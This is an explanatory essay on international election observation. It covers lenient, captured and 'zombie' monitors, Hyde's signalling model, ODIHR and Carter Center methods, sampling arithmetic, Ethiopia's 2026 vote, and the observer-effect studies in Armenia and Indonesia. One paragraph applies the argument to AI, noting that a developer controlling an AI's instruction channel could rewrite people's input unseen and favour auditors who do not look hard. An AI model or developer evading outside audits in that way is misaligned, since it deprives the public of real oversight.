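# International election observation and the problem of lenient or captured monitors

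## What election observers do and why governments invite them

International election observation is the practice of sending foreigners to watch a country's election and publish a judgement of it. They work as an election observation mission, an official foreign delegation that the host government accredits to observe and report on the vote, but not to run or correct it. Long-term observers live in a region for weeks before and after the vote, while short-term observers come for a few days to visit polling stations and watch the count. The political scientist Judith Kelley (2012), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, surveyed the final reports of missions from 1975 to 2004. She found that missions averaged 80 observers on election day, 24 days in the country and a report of about 39 pages, though all three varied widely. A mission cannot annul a result or order a recount, so its influence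 depends on how much weight other people give its published verdict.

Election observation differs from election assistance, which means helping the authorities hold the vote with training, equipment or advice. Kelley excludes purely technical assistance missions from her count. Helping with an election can make it harder to judge impartially. In 1996 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body spanning Europe, Central Asia and North America, supervised the election in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Kelley cites this as a case where heavy investment in the vote biased the organisation's view of it.

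Party agents watch on behalf of a candidate and do not claim to be neutral. Citizen observers are non-partisan and come from the country, so they can work on a scale that foreigners cannot match. In the Philippines, the citizens' group NAMFREL fielded 500,000 volunteers for the 1986 presidential election, according to Bordewich, Davis-Roberts and Carroll in *International Election Observation*. Citizen groups often gather the figures for a parallel vote tabulation, an independent estimate of the result from the counts at a random sample of polling stations. But a hostile government can deny them accreditation, call them partisans, or accredit its own loyalists in their place. Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, considers foreign observers harder to discredit because they earn their reputations abroad.

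### How the practice spread

Foreigners had judged votes long before the 1950s, mostly in territories that were not sovereign or in countries just out of a war. A European commission observed elections in Moldavia and Wallachia in 1857, and the United States, Britain and France sent 1,155 observers to Greece in 1946. It was new for a sovereign government to ask outsiders to judge an ordinary election, and the first requests failed. Costa Rica's government, led by a committed democrat, asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States (OAS) to observe its election of February 1958, but neither sent an official mission. That October Fulgencio Batista, the Cuban dictator, who was losing American support and fighting Fidel Castro's rebels, asked the same two organisations, which replied that they lacked the facilities.

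The OAS changed its position in January 1962, when its members agreed that helping a state keep its democratic commitments at its request was not intervention. The secretary general then sent three people to Costa Rica's election without seeking the governing body's approval. The OAS called the trip technical assistance, and the three reported first to the Costa Rican government. Most missions in the following years sent one or two observers to the capital on election day and rarely criticised anything. The UN continued to refuse sovereign states' requests for observers until 1990.

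The end of the Cold War quickly made election observation more common. Kelley (2008), in *Assessing the Complex Evolution of Norms*, found that in countries that were not yet established democracies, observers attended fewer than 10% of elections on average between 1975 and 1987, 28% in 1989, 44% in 1990 and 81.5% in 2004. Hyde, using her own dataset, puts the figure for 2006 at more than 80% of elections.

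Observers also became more willing to criticize elections. Before Panama's 1989 election, the military ruler Manuel Noriega and his candidate tried to limit one mission to former US presidents Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford, Carter's wife and three staff. Carter threatened to stay away, got a full mission, and used a parallel tabulation to expose the government's false results. Bordewich and colleagues report that observers seriously questioned only four elections in the 1980s, compared with sixteen in 2000 alone.

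### Who sends observers, and what they promised in 2005

Intergovernmental bodies run many of the missions. These bodies include the OAS, the European Union, the African Union and the OSCE's Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which is the main observer in Europe, Central Asia and North America. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of post-Soviet states, also sends missions. Member states pay directly for EU, ODIHR and OAS missions, according to the ACE Project, an online encyclopaedia of elections. The governments that ODIHR and the OAS observe therefore help fund the missions.

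Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) such as the Carter Center must find outside donors for each election. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, sends short delegations of politicians who have their own careers and friendships to protect. No arrangement gives full independence. Kelley found that small NGOs criticise more freely than large intergovernmental bodies, while the large bodies have the money and political leverage. She adds that an NGO that depends on an intergovernmental body's grants can end up serving that body's interests.

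These organisations wrote down common rules only after a bad experience in Zimbabwe. Before the 2000 parliamentary election, Robert Mugabe's government issued a general invitation to observers, then kept changing the terms until election day. It banned NGOs, refused anyone from the United Kingdom, and kept Kenyans and Nigerians off the EU's team. The EU stayed and reported serious flaws, while the Organization of African Unity and observers from the Southern African Development Community praised the vote as free and fair. When missions contradict each other about the same election, a government can quote whichever verdict it prefers.

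International IDEA's *The Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* dates the first informal work on common rules to 2001. That work led to the United Nations' *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), which more than twenty organisations endorsed in New York that October and 55 now endorse. The first endorsers included the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) but not the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS).

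The Declaration bars missions from accepting money or infrastructure from the government whose election they are judging. Missions should disclose their other sources of funding on reasonable request, and nobody with a political or economic conflict of interest may serve.

The terms on access require the host to invite the mission early enough for it to examine the whole process. The host must give observers access to every stage of the election and all voting technology, without requiring non-disclosure agreements, and let them travel anywhere and talk to anyone. It may not choose the mission's members or cap their number, and it must not punish citizens who give observers information.

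The host government guarantees that the mission can publish without interference. The mission must give the public a preliminary statement after the vote and a final report later. It should also stay away if its presence would lend legitimacy to a plainly undemocratic election, or at least say publicly that its presence lends none.

None of this is legally binding. Only the host can grant access, and a mission that does not get it has no real sanction except to leave. But Kelley points out that when credible observers avoid the hard cases, observers friendly to the government are likely to take their place.

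### Hyde's signalling argument

Hyde, who has worked as an observer, uses the economics of used cars to explain why a government that plans to steal an election would let foreigners observe it. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so someone selling a good car needs some proof of quality, such as a warranty, that someone selling a bad car would find expensive to copy. Governments seeking foreign support are in the same position as these sellers.

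She argues that powerful states and lenders direct aid, trade, investment, membership of international organisations and prestige towards governments they believe to be democratic. Any autocrat can promise reform and hold a vote, so a sincere democrat looks for a more convincing act, one that would hurt a cheat more, such as inviting observers. An honest government that invites them gives up a little sovereignty, while a dishonest one risks exposure, has to spend effort on concealment, and may lose some of its stolen votes if officials behave better under observation.

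Once leaders committed to democracy routinely invite observers, outsiders come to expect it, and a refusal starts to look like an admission of cheating. When Iran held its disputed 2009 election without foreign observers, US President Barack Obama cited their absence in explaining why he could not vouch for the result. A leader who intends to cheat, whom Hyde calls a pseudo-democrat, must therefore either refuse observers and face certain suspicion or invite them and risk being caught.

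Some simple algebra makes the gamble clearer, though it leaves out parts of Hyde's model, such as the odds of winning the vote. Let *B* be the value of foreign support after a favourable verdict and *R* its value after a refusal to invite. Let *q* be the chance that observers approve a rigged election, *s* the cost in sovereignty of hosting them, and *m* the cost of hiding fraud from them. Suppose also that a damning report leaves a government no worse off than a refusal would, a possibility that Kelley raises. Inviting observers then pays a cheat when

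*q*(*B* − *R*) > *s* + *m*.

For an honest government, *q* is close to 1 and *m* is zero, so it needs only *B* − *R* > *s* to gain from inviting observers. In an invented example where approval is worth 100 more than refusal, hosting reduces the payoff by 5 and concealment reduces it by 20, a cheating government should invite observers whenever its chance of approval is above one in four. Before the practice spread, refusing observers proved nothing, so *R* was close to *B* and neither kind of government had much reason to invite them.

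The Cold War record fits this account. Until 1989, only anti-communist governments could expect Western rewards for democracy, and Hyde finds that Nicaragua, which switched alliances during the period, was the only Soviet ally to invite observers. Bulgaria, Hungary, Mongolia and many others began inviting them between 1989 and 1994. The evidence on money is less clear. Donors halted more than $375 million in budget support after Ethiopia's 2005 election, but they were reacting to the killing of protesters as well as to observers' criticism, so it is unclear how much the criticism contributed.

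Kelley explains the start of the practice differently, giving more credit to ideas about human rights and self-determination, and to the NGOs, officials and politicians who campaigned on them. She argues that calculation alone does not explain why observation spread so fast or why democracy promoters settled on elections. Hyde replies that the would-be campaigners at first refused to observe, and that the UN, the OAS and even Carter had to be asked. Hyde is more convincing on the early years, because the invitations plainly came before the campaign. The two largely agree on the later years, which are the ones that matter for the quality of observers. Both hold that once honest governments invited observers, other governments had something to lose by refusing, so those that cheated invited them too.

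Some governments still don't invite observers. A one-party state has little to gain from inviting them, since their presence would not convince anyone that it is a democracy. Egypt could refuse for a long time because its strategic value secured American support anyway. Established democracies did not need observers to show that they were democratic, but many began inviting ODIHR after 2000, partly to answer charges of hypocrisy. The United States, however, switched to refusing in 2026.

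### The appeal of a weak observer

A host government has little control over the size of the reward but considerable control over who observes the election. In the inequality above, a weak observer raises *q*, because approval is more likely, and lowers *m*, because the fraud needs less hiding. If the observer is weak enough, a cheating government faces the same calculation as an honest one, and outsiders learn nothing from the invitation. However, donors who know that an observer is weak will discount its praise. The ideal observer for a cheating government is therefore one that is weak but has a good reputation. The next best is one whose praise at least makes a credible mission's criticism less clear-cut, as happened in Zimbabwe.

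Kelley's figures suggest how much incumbents gain by inviting lenient monitors rather than strict ones. She classed an organisation as high quality if it criticised highly problematic elections at least half the time. The incumbent side lost power in 35% of elections with such monitors present, about 15% with only low-quality monitors and about 12% with none. Governments choose whom to invite, so part of the gap surely reflects the kind of government that accepts a strict observer. Even so, a ruler with low-quality monitors seems about as likely to keep power as one with none, and also gets an endorsement of the election. Kelley also found many cases where monitors were too lenient but no evidence that they invented fraud, so their errors favour the host government.

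Picking the observer is not the only way round observation. A host can also move fraud to places, times or methods that observers do not watch, which is known as displacement. But where the fault lies with the observers themselves, it helps to keep three conditions apart:

- A **lenient monitor** is a capable and honest body that softens its verdict for political or practical reasons.
- A **captured monitor** is a capable body whose members the government under judgement has bought or made dependent on it.
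- A **zombie monitor** looks like an observation mission but is neither willing nor able to report fraud; Bush, Cottiero and Prather, in *Zombies Ahead*, find that such groups are still growing in number.

Little in the signalling argument is specific to elections, and Hyde herself extends it to credit ratings and weapons inspections. It may also apply to artificial intelligence. An AI's instruction channel is the whole path by which people's decisions about what it should do reach it, from the collection of their input to the rules its developers train it on and the prompts it receives. Someone who controlled that path could drop or rewrite what people asked for, and the public could not easily notice. A developer that wants the public's trust therefore has a reason to invite outside auditors. But the developer also controls the records they need and may well pay their fees, and if it has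 something to hide, it will prefer respected auditors who do not look very hard.

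## How ODIHR and the Carter Center reach a verdict

ODIHR and the Carter Center both publish their methods, so readers can follow how they reach a verdict, from the invitation to the final report, and see where a host government can interfere. ODIHR's *Election Observation Handbook* (2010), which draws on more than 230 elections, gives the fuller account.

### From the invitation to election day

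The OSCE's member states gave each other a standing invitation to observe their elections in 1990, and in 1999 they promised to invite ODIHR itself. But each government still sends a written invitation before a vote, and it can choose not to. Russia sent none for its 2026 parliamentary elections, and the OSCE could do little beyond protesting. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (OSCE PA), a body of national politicians separate from PACE, protested in *Russian Federation continues to violate international commitments in a worrying pattern*, where its president, Pere Joan Pons, called the missing invitation a serious breach of Russia's commitments.

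ODIHR can start preparing before the invitation arrives. Its staff spend a few days in the country on a needs assessment mission several months before the vote. They meet election officials, ministries, parties, journalists and civil society groups. They want to know whether people trust the process, whether voters have a real choice and whether the government acted on ODIHR's earlier recommendations. They then publish a report recommending what kind of mission to send and how many observers to request. A government can weaken this stage by calling an early election, which may leave no time for an assessment.

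ODIHR's minimum conditions largely match the access terms in the 2005 Declaration of Principles, and ODIHR may decline to observe if the host refuses them. ODIHR, not the host, chooses the format. When Russia's delegation criticised ODIHR's methods, the British ambassador Neil Bush replied that the member states had themselves given ODIHR the mandate to decide how to observe (*UK voices support for OSCE/ODIHR's election observation methodology*).

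A full election observation mission has a core team, long-term observers and short-term observers. A limited mission leaves out the short-term observers. An election assessment mission is smaller still, with about a dozen analysts who spend roughly two weeks on particular issues, such as campaign finance, and publish only a final report. It is hard to tell from the size of a mission what ODIHR thinks of an election, because it sends smaller missions both where people already trust the polling and where there is so little competition that watching the polling would be pointless. An authoritarian government could therefore present a small mission as a sign of confidence.

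For a full mission, 10 to 15 foreign analysts open an office in the capital six to eight weeks before the vote. They include specialists in election law, election administration, party politics and the media, and a statistician joins them shortly before polling day. ODIHR hires them through an open call, and its director appoints the head of mission. The host has no say in these appointments. However, ODIHR's election work depends on the OSCE's common budget, which the member states approve by consensus, so any member can delay the money, including a host that ODIHR has just criticised.

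Member states recruit most of the observers and lend them to ODIHR's mission, paying all the costs of the short-term observers and most of the costs of the long-term ones. No state may supply more than 10% of the number ODIHR requests in either group. Since 2001 a separate fund has paid for observers from poorer or less active member states, mostly in the Balkans, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. Nobody may observe an election in their own country. A host with several allies in the OSCE could still get sympathetic people into a mission, but ODIHR pairs observers of different nationalities, and each short-term pair has to agree on what it reports.

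The long-term observers arrive about a week after the core team and stay until at least a week after the vote. Each pair of observers lives in one region, talks to local officials, candidates and journalists, and reports to the capital every week. The core team uses this material in interim reports, which give the authorities a chance to fix problems before the vote. A dishonest government can also learn from these reports what ODIHR has noticed. During these weeks the host can withhold information or discourage people from talking. It could also pressure the mission's interpreters and drivers, who are usually its own citizens.

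### Polling, counting and the published text

A typical mission has several hundred short-term observers, according to ODIHR's *Methodology*. They usually arrive four days before the vote and must attend a briefing. On election day each pair visits about ten polling stations, stays 30 to 60 minutes at each, and fills in a standard form. The questions include whether the ballot boxes are properly sealed, whether voters can mark their ballots in secret, and whether unauthorised people are interfering. The pair also rates each station on a four-point scale from very good to very bad. The statistician looks for inconsistent forms, such as one that reports ballot stuffing but rates the station "good", and works out which irregularities tend to go with bad ratings.

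A mission with 300 observers would make about 1,500 visits to polling stations. ODIHR describes its observers as randomly deployed and treats their findings on voting as representative of the country, but its own instructions do not support this. The mission gives each pair of observers an area, and the pair decides which stations to visit and in what order. Some pairs will prefer stations close to a good road, while others will return to one that looked suspicious, as ODIHR encourages. Both habits can distort the national percentages. In Armenia in 2003, however, the assignment was much closer to random.

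Officials can behave well for the 45 minutes that observers are in the room, so observer pairs tell only their long-term observers where they plan to go. If the official in charge of a polling station objects to their presence, observers may explain their accreditation but must not argue. They follow the official's instructions and report what happened.

ODIHR considers fraud more likely while votes are being counted and added up than during voting, but it covers those stages least. Observers work in pairs, and each pair can watch only one count, so 300 observers would see at most 150 counts. Some pairs then travel with the results to the tabulation centre, where officials add up the figures from many stations. There, the observers check that the numbers from their own station have not changed on the way. Officials can obstruct observers by keeping them too far away to see the ballots, refusing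 them a copy of the results sheet, or shutting them out of the room where staff enter the figures into a computer.

The observers hold regional debriefings early the next morning, and the mission publishes its preliminary statement that afternoon, usually before the authorities have announced final results or dealt with complaints. ODIHR usually writes this statement jointly with delegations of parliamentarians. Under a 1997 agreement that the ACE Project summarises, a special co-ordinator, normally a senior member of the OSCE PA, may present it together with ODIHR's head of mission. ODIHR therefore has to negotiate the mission's most widely reported text with politicians, most of whom have been in the country for only a few days. A host that cannot influence ODIHR's analysts can try to influence the politicians. In Azerbaijan in 2013, the two groups publicly disagreed.

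ODIHR alone issues the final report, about two months after the election. The report covers the whole process, including complaints and appeals, and recommends changes to law and practice. It does not certify the result. The core team normally goes home two weeks after the vote, so if a government drags out the count or the court cases, most of the observers may leave before these end, although ODIHR can keep some on.

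The host government has more control over follow-up than over any other stage. OSCE states have promised to act promptly on ODIHR's recommendations, but ODIHR admitted in 2010 that it lacked the resources for systematic follow-up and that success depended on the government's political will. If a government keeps ignoring the recommendations, ODIHR may decide that another mission would only repeat them. It may then send a smaller one or none at all, which does little to punish a government that wants less scrutiny.

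### The Carter Center's invitations, money and legal yardstick

The Carter Center runs much smaller missions than ODIHR. The Carter Center (2016) reported averaging 32 observers on election day in its first decade of observing and 50 between 2010 and 2014. ACE Project's *The Structure of International Election Observation Missions* puts a comprehensive Carter Center mission at 16 observers or more, compared with over 100 for ODIHR. The Center compensates partly by staying longer, and prefers to have long-term observers in place for at least three months. It first used long-term observers in Liberia in 1997, when it sent two.

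The Carter Center observes an election only if the government has officially invited it. It then considers whether its presence is likely to make a difference, whether it can raise the money, and whether the country is safe enough. Its conditions on access are much like ODIHR's. The Center has sometimes declined to observe when a government plainly had no intention of holding a legitimate election, but it has also observed some bad elections to draw attention to the problems.

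Between 1989 and 2014 the Carter Center withdrew four planned missions. It left Togo in 1993, after ten months of preparation, because there was no credible opposition. It observed the first round of Peru's 2000 election but withdrew before the runoff, and it cancelled its Nigerian mission in 2003, when the election still had no firm timetable. It withdrew from Bangladesh in 2001 only because it had suspended staff travel after the September 11 attacks. The other three withdrawals were over the conduct of an election, in a period when the Center observed nearly a hundred. It may have chosen its missions well, but its threat to leave would be more convincing if it had left more often.

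The Carter Center raises money separately for each mission, which protects it from the OSCE's budget problem because the host has no vote on the funding. But its donors include government agencies, whose interests affect which elections it observes.

Jimmy Carter often mediated between the parties, which could make a harsh verdict harder to write because a mediator needs to stay on good terms with the government. He brokered agreements on verifying the results in the Dominican Republic in 1990 and on reducing obstacles for voters in East Jerusalem in 2005. When he wrote to the Dominican president in 1996 about the detention of opposition supporters, many prominent Dominicans called it interference. The Center says that such direct interventions were more common in its early years. ODIHR tries to avoid a similar conflict by giving no election assistance just before or during a mission.

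The Carter Center assesses elections against public international law. Its staff start with the treaties that the host country has joined, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 25 guarantees the right to vote and stand in genuine periodic elections by secret ballot. They keep a public database of these obligations. For each part of the process, from voter registration to the settling of disputes, they compare what the observers saw with what the treaties require. In a regional example from the ACE Project, a southern African requirement that the law provide for regularly scheduled elections falls under the Center's heading of "periodic elections". A government that has accepted a treaty cannot easily complain that foreigners have imposed their own standards.

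ODIHR works similarly, but starts from the commitments that OSCE states made to each other in 1990 and afterwards, then considers treaties and national law.

Neither yardstick settles how much each violation should count. David Carroll and Avery Davis-Roberts of the Carter Center, quoted by the ACE Project, call this the most difficult challenge in observation. The Center accepts that the judgement is partly subjective and that a country just out of a civil war may not meet the same benchmarks as a stable democracy. It also asks whether the problems were serious enough to alter the outcome. That last test could favour a popular incumbent who broke many rules but would have won anyway. An honest mission has more room to be lenient when it weighs violations than when it collects evidence.

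### Why they avoid "free and fair"

For many years observers summed up an election by calling it "free and fair" or refusing to. Democracy Reporting International's *Forget 'International Standards' for Election Evaluation* explains why most have stopped. The phrase has no clear definition, and states never agreed on it as a benchmark. It also encouraged journalists to reduce a long report to a yes or no. In 1997 the political scientists Jørgen Elklit and Palle Svensson argued that the phrase had no fixed, universal standard behind it, and the 2005 Declaration of Principles leaves it out.

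ODIHR sums up its standards in seven words: universal, equal, fair, secret, free, transparent and accountable. An election can meet some of these and fail others. For example, voters might mark their ballots in secret and officials might count them honestly after a campaign in which state television ignored the opposition. ODIHR would criticise the media coverage and the unequal conditions but give the count a good mark, and a one-phrase verdict would have to leave out one of those findings.

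The old phrase was easy for the public to understand, and withholding it was a clear rebuke. A longer, detailed statement almost always contains some praise, which the host's press office can quote without the rest.

### Checking the count with a sample

A parallel vote tabulation can come close to showing whether the national result matches the ballots, because it uses the counts themselves. Forms from polling stations cannot show this. The organisers draw a sample of stations before the vote and keep the list secret. An observer at each sampled station watches the count and sends in the figures.

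Suppose a candidate's share varies between stations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, meaning that stations typically lie about that far from the average. The uncertainty in the sample average shrinks with the square root of the number of stations. With 900 stations, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × 15 / √900 = 0.98,

or about 1 point either way. This treats all stations as the same size, whereas a real tabulation also has to allow for differences in the number of votes. The total number of stations in the country hardly matters, provided it is much larger than 900. To halve the margin, however, the organisers would need 3,600 stations. An opinion poll of 900 individual voters would have a margin of about 3 points, and would also depend on people answering truthfully.

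If the authorities announce 53% for the president and the tabulation estimates 48%, the gap is about five times the margin of error, and the most likely explanation is that someone changed the figures after the stations counted them. The tabulation cannot settle who won if the official result is 50.4% and the estimate is 49.8%. It also cannot detect fraud that happened before the count, because stuffed ballots and the votes of intimidated people are included in both the official result and the sample.

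The method also depends on getting figures from nearly every station in the sample. If officials turn observers away from 100 of the 900 stations, and the president's share there is 10 points higher than in the rest, leaving those stations out lowers the estimate by about 1.1 points, more than the margin of error. A host can therefore damage a tabulation without knowing much about it, by keeping observers out of some counts or refusing to give them the figures.

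A foreign mission rarely has enough people to do this alone. ODIHR could attend 150 counts with 300 observers, which would give a margin of error of about 2.4 points, but only if it picked the stations at random. Citizen groups can cover far more stations, and foreign missions sometimes help them, as the Carter Center did in Mozambique in 2004.

### Ethiopia in 2026: what 208 visits can detect

A dispute over Ethiopia's general election of 1 June 2026 shows why the choice of stations matters. The African Union (AU) and the Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), an East African regional bloc, sent missions that praised the vote. The Oromo Federalist Congress, an opposition party, rejected their assessment, saying the observers had visited only 208 of some 52,000 polling stations (Diarra 2026, *Oromo Opposition Disputes Ethiopia Observers*).

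The figure comes from the party, which had a reason to make the missions' work look limited, but it is plausible. Xinhua's *Ethiopia's general election conducted peacefully despite security challenges* (2026) reports that the AU sent 73 observers and IGAD 27. If all 100 had worked in pairs, 208 visits would come to about four per pair, well below the ten ODIHR expects.

It sounds damning that the observers saw only 0.4% of the stations, but a small fraction is not a problem in itself. If a problem affects a share *p* of stations, the chance that *n* random visits include at least one affected station is

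1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of stations have a problem, 208 visits have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁸) of including at least one of them. If 0.1% have a problem, still 52 stations, the chance is only about 19%. Even if observers found nothing wrong on all 208 visits, they could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a problem in 1.4% of stations, or about 740.

These figures assume that observers recognise the problem whenever they visit an affected station. Ballot stuffing may take ten minutes in a day of voting. If a pair visiting an affected station has a one in four chance of seeing it, the chance of catching a problem in 1% of stations drops from 88% to about 41%.

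They also assume that the visits are random. Suppose observers stay in the safer half of the country, and 90% of the affected stations are in the other half. Only 0.2% of stations in the safer half then have the problem, and 208 visits have about a 34% chance of finding one. If all the affected stations are in the other half, the chance is zero, however many visits the observers make. Clustering also reduces the chance of finding a problem. If the same local boss controls ten neighbouring stations, a pair that visits all ten learns little more than it would from one. In that case, 208 visits amount to about 21 independent ones, with a 19% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of areas. A host can cause any of these failures by declaring some regions unsafe or by moving the fraud to places that observers seldom reach.

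In Ethiopia, real insecurity made a national random sample impossible. There was no voting in 38 constituencies in Tigray and eight in Amhara. The AU mission reported that 6,400 polling stations across 46 constituencies were inactive, according to allAfrica's *AU, IGAD Observers Publish Conflicting Reports On Ethiopia's Vote* (2026). If the party's total of 52,000 includes them, about one station in eight was inactive. However many working stations observers visited, they could not learn how those communities would have voted.

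The two missions also disagreed on basic facts. The AU reported 50.5 million registered voters and 47 parties, while IGAD reported 54 million and 42. The AU announced a separate vote for soldiers and displaced people on 8 June that the election board had not mentioned. The missions presented their findings two days after the vote, so these may be hurried mistakes, but they suggest that neither mission had checked its figures closely with the board or with the other.

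The AU mission reported the closed stations and the insecurity, but its head, the former Kenyan president Uhuru Kenyatta, told the press that voting had taken place in a "peaceful, transparent and orderly manner". That may well have been true of the stations his observers saw. When the board announced the results later that month, the AU's commissioner for political affairs, Bankole Adeoye, went further and called the election a significant step forward for Ethiopian democracy (allAfrica, *Ethiopia's Peaceful Seventh General Election Marks Major Democratic Progress, Says African Union*, 2026).

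## Armenia in 2003 and Indonesia in 2004: does an observer's visit reduce fraud?

Observers can reduce fraud without detecting any, if officials are less willing to cheat when a foreigner might walk in. Comparing countries cannot show whether this happens, because governments choose whether to invite observers. A better test is to compare polling stations within one election. If observers visit randomly chosen stations, those stations should otherwise resemble the rest, and any difference in the results should come from the visits.

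### Armenia's near-random visits

Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, recognised that Armenia's presidential election of 19 February 2003 came close to providing this test. President Robert Kocharian faced eight challengers, and his side did most of the cheating. ODIHR's observers reported significant irregularities at more than 10% of the stations they visited, including ballot stuffing, vote buying and people voting more than once. Even so, the election commission published the results for each station, which governments that cheat often keep private.

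ODIHR sent 233 observers for the first round. Its staff gave each team a list of polling stations chosen from the complete national list, aiming only to cover urban and rural areas across the whole country and to stop teams from overlapping. The staff knew roughly where each station was but had no figures on its voters. They told the teams to keep to their lists and not pick stations that looked convenient or suspicious. The staff did not use a random draw, so Hyde calls the assignment "as if" random. She adds that Armenians did not vote along clear social or party lines, so the staff would have found it hard to favour one candidate's strongholds deliberately.

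Hyde measured Kocharian's share of the official vote at each station. It averaged 54.2% at stations that observers did not visit and 48.3% at those they did, a gap of 5.9 percentage points. Nationally he won 49.48%, just short of the majority he needed, and faced Stepan Demirchian in a runoff on 5 March. ODIHR sent 193 observers and drew up their lists in the same way. This time the gap was 2.0 points. The two rounds of visits divided the stations into four groups:

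| | No visit in round two | Visit in round two |
|---|---|---|
| **No visit in round one** | 755 | 260 |
| **Visit in round one** | 385 | 363 |

Stations that observers had visited in round one gave Kocharian about 4 points less in round two. Hyde infers that a first visit made officials more cautious the next time, perhaps because they expected the observers to return. She describes the 4 points as the effect at stations that had no second visit, but her regression covers all 1,763 stations, and observers returned to almost half of those they had visited before. A simpler possible explanation is that observers went more often to places where Kocharian was unpopular, so he would have done worse there in both rounds even without their visits.

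Hyde also suggests that observers may have caused the runoff. They visited 42% of the stations in round one and, by the estimate in her article, lowered Kocharian's share there by 5.8 points. This would have reduced his national share by about 2.4 points (0.42 × 5.8), so without observers he would have won outright with about 51.9%. He was only 0.52 points short of a majority, so even a reduction of about 1.2 points at each visited station (0.52 / 0.42) would have been enough to cause the runoff. The calculation assumes that all stations were the same size and that nobody moved the fraud to unvisited stations, although Ichino and Schuendeln found signs of parties doing so in Ghana in 2008.

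### How much of the gap came from Yerevan

The observers covered the country unevenly, visiting 26% of the stations in the Shirak region and 70% of those in Yerevan, the capital. Hyde replies that Yerevan's stations serve more voters, and that coverage was more even by number of voters, with one visited station for every 2,300 to 4,000 people in each region. But her main result compares stations, so it matters whether the visited stations were typical. *Lab 2*, a university course exercise that uses her data, shows that they were not, since observers visited 47% of urban stations and 36% of rural ones, and the places they visited had almost three times as many voters per square kilometre.

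Policy Forum Armenia (2012), a research group based in Washington, repeated Hyde's analysis with an adjustment for whether a station was in Yerevan. The estimated first-round effect fell from 6 points to 2 because Kocharian's share was about 16 points lower in Yerevan than elsewhere, and Yerevan accounted for 36% of visited stations but only 12% of unvisited ones. Even if the visits had no effect, his share would have been about 0.24 × 16, or 3.9 points, lower at visited stations, which is two-thirds of the gap Hyde found.

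Hyde's own adjustment, for urban areas and closeness to the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, left the effect almost unchanged at 5.5 points. However, her urban category combined Yerevan with provincial cities, where observers were often much scarcer. They visited 86% of stations in Kentron, a district of central Yerevan, but only 17% in the provincial city of Gyumri. The same problem affects a result in *Lab 2*, where the gap is 7.8 points in urban areas and 2.8 in rural ones. Much of the urban gap may be a difference between the capital and other cities.

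As her main check on the assignment of observers, Hyde tested whether first-round results predicted which stations they would visit in the second round. She found no significant link with turnout or with either leading candidate's share, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. It also provides little evidence about how stations were chosen for the first-round visits, which produced the larger effect. Hyde also reports that, outside Yerevan, observers were twice as likely to visit a station in the second round if they had been there in the first, so the two sets of visits were not independent.

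The adjusted figure of 2 points could be too low. Observers visited so many of Yerevan's stations that officials at the rest had good reason to expect them too. If that expectation reduced fraud across the city, adjusting for Yerevan removes part of the real effect. But Policy Forum Armenia points to differences in education, political activism and emigration between the capital and the rest of the country, which could affect votes even without observers. The true effect is probably closer to 2 points than to 6. The margin of error on the adjusted estimate is about 2 points either way, so observers may have caused the runoff, but the data cannot establish that they did.

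The group found a similar gap in Armenia's 2008 presidential election, of 6 points, or 4.5 after adjusting for Yerevan. It could not assume that the visits were close to random that year, so it tried to correct for this by using each district's distance from Yerevan and its share of visited stations in 2003 to predict where observers would go. This raised the estimate to 10 points, but the method works only if distance from Yerevan affects votes solely through the observers, which is hard to believe.

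A lower vote share is also only indirect evidence of less fraud. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* notes that observers' presence may have changed how people behaved. Frightened voters, for example, may feel safer choosing the opposition when a foreign observer is present. In Armenia this could have affected only people who voted during or after a short visit, so it probably explains little of the gap. But an experiment in Indonesia showed that observers can change the vote even where there is little sign of fraud.

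### Indonesia: more votes for the incumbent

The Carter Center let Hyde help plan its observers' visits for Indonesia's presidential runoff on 20 September 2004, in what she believes was the first attempt to assign international observers at random. The incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, was behind Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono in the polls, and few people expected blatant fraud. The Center's staff first chose areas that observers could reach within a day and visit in reasonable safety. Within each area, the planners selected villages and urban neighbourhoods at regular intervals from a full list, starting at an arbitrary point. Because the staff did not choose the areas at random, the results apply only to those areas, not to Indonesia as a whole.

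Hyde analysed 1,822 villages in 19 areas, after dropping another area where the team had ignored its list. The observers had 414 of these villages on their lists but reached only 94 of them. They also visited 22 unlisted villages, sometimes by accident. Hyde compared all the listed villages with all the unlisted ones, whether or not observers arrived. Only the lists were random, so this comparison keeps the benefit of randomisation. Comparing the visited villages with the rest would be misleading, because villages that are easy to find may vote differently from remote ones.

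Megawati received about 6.5% more votes in the listed villages than in the others, or about 91 more in an average village. She did better in the listed villages in 15 of the 19 areas. The effect of an actual visit should be larger, because most listed villages never saw an observer. Observers reached 23% of the listed villages and under 2% of the others, so being listed raised the chance of a visit by about 21 percentage points. Dividing 6.5% by 0.21 gives about 31%. Hyde's full calculation gives 32%, or about 446 extra votes for Megawati in each visited village.

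The 446 extra votes are too many to have come from the visited stations alone. Indonesia had about 155 million eligible voters and more than 500,000 polling stations, so a typical station served about 300 people. Observers went to only about one and a half stations in each village they visited. Those stations would have had fewer than 500 registered voters between them, most of whom would have voted anyway. If the estimate is right, news of the observers must have changed what happened at other stations in the village. The true effect may also have been much smaller, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 57%.

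Hyde thinks the extra votes came from stations staying open longer. Voting was due to run from 7:00 to 13:00, but stations could close from 11:30 if everyone on the register had voted. Some closed earlier than that, before all their voters had come. Many observers told officials or implied that they might return for the closing, which would have encouraged officials to follow the rules. Megawati's supporters may have been slower to vote because she was expected to lose and the large Golkar party was divided over its endorsement of her. If so, longer voting hours would have helped her.

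Two findings support this account. Megawati did somewhat better in villages with higher turnout, and Yudhoyono's vote did not fall significantly where observers were due to go, as it should have if observers had stopped people from cheating for him. But Hyde proposed this explanation after getting an unexpected result, and she doesn't report closing times for individual stations. Her evidence that observers changed the vote is stronger than her evidence of how they did it.

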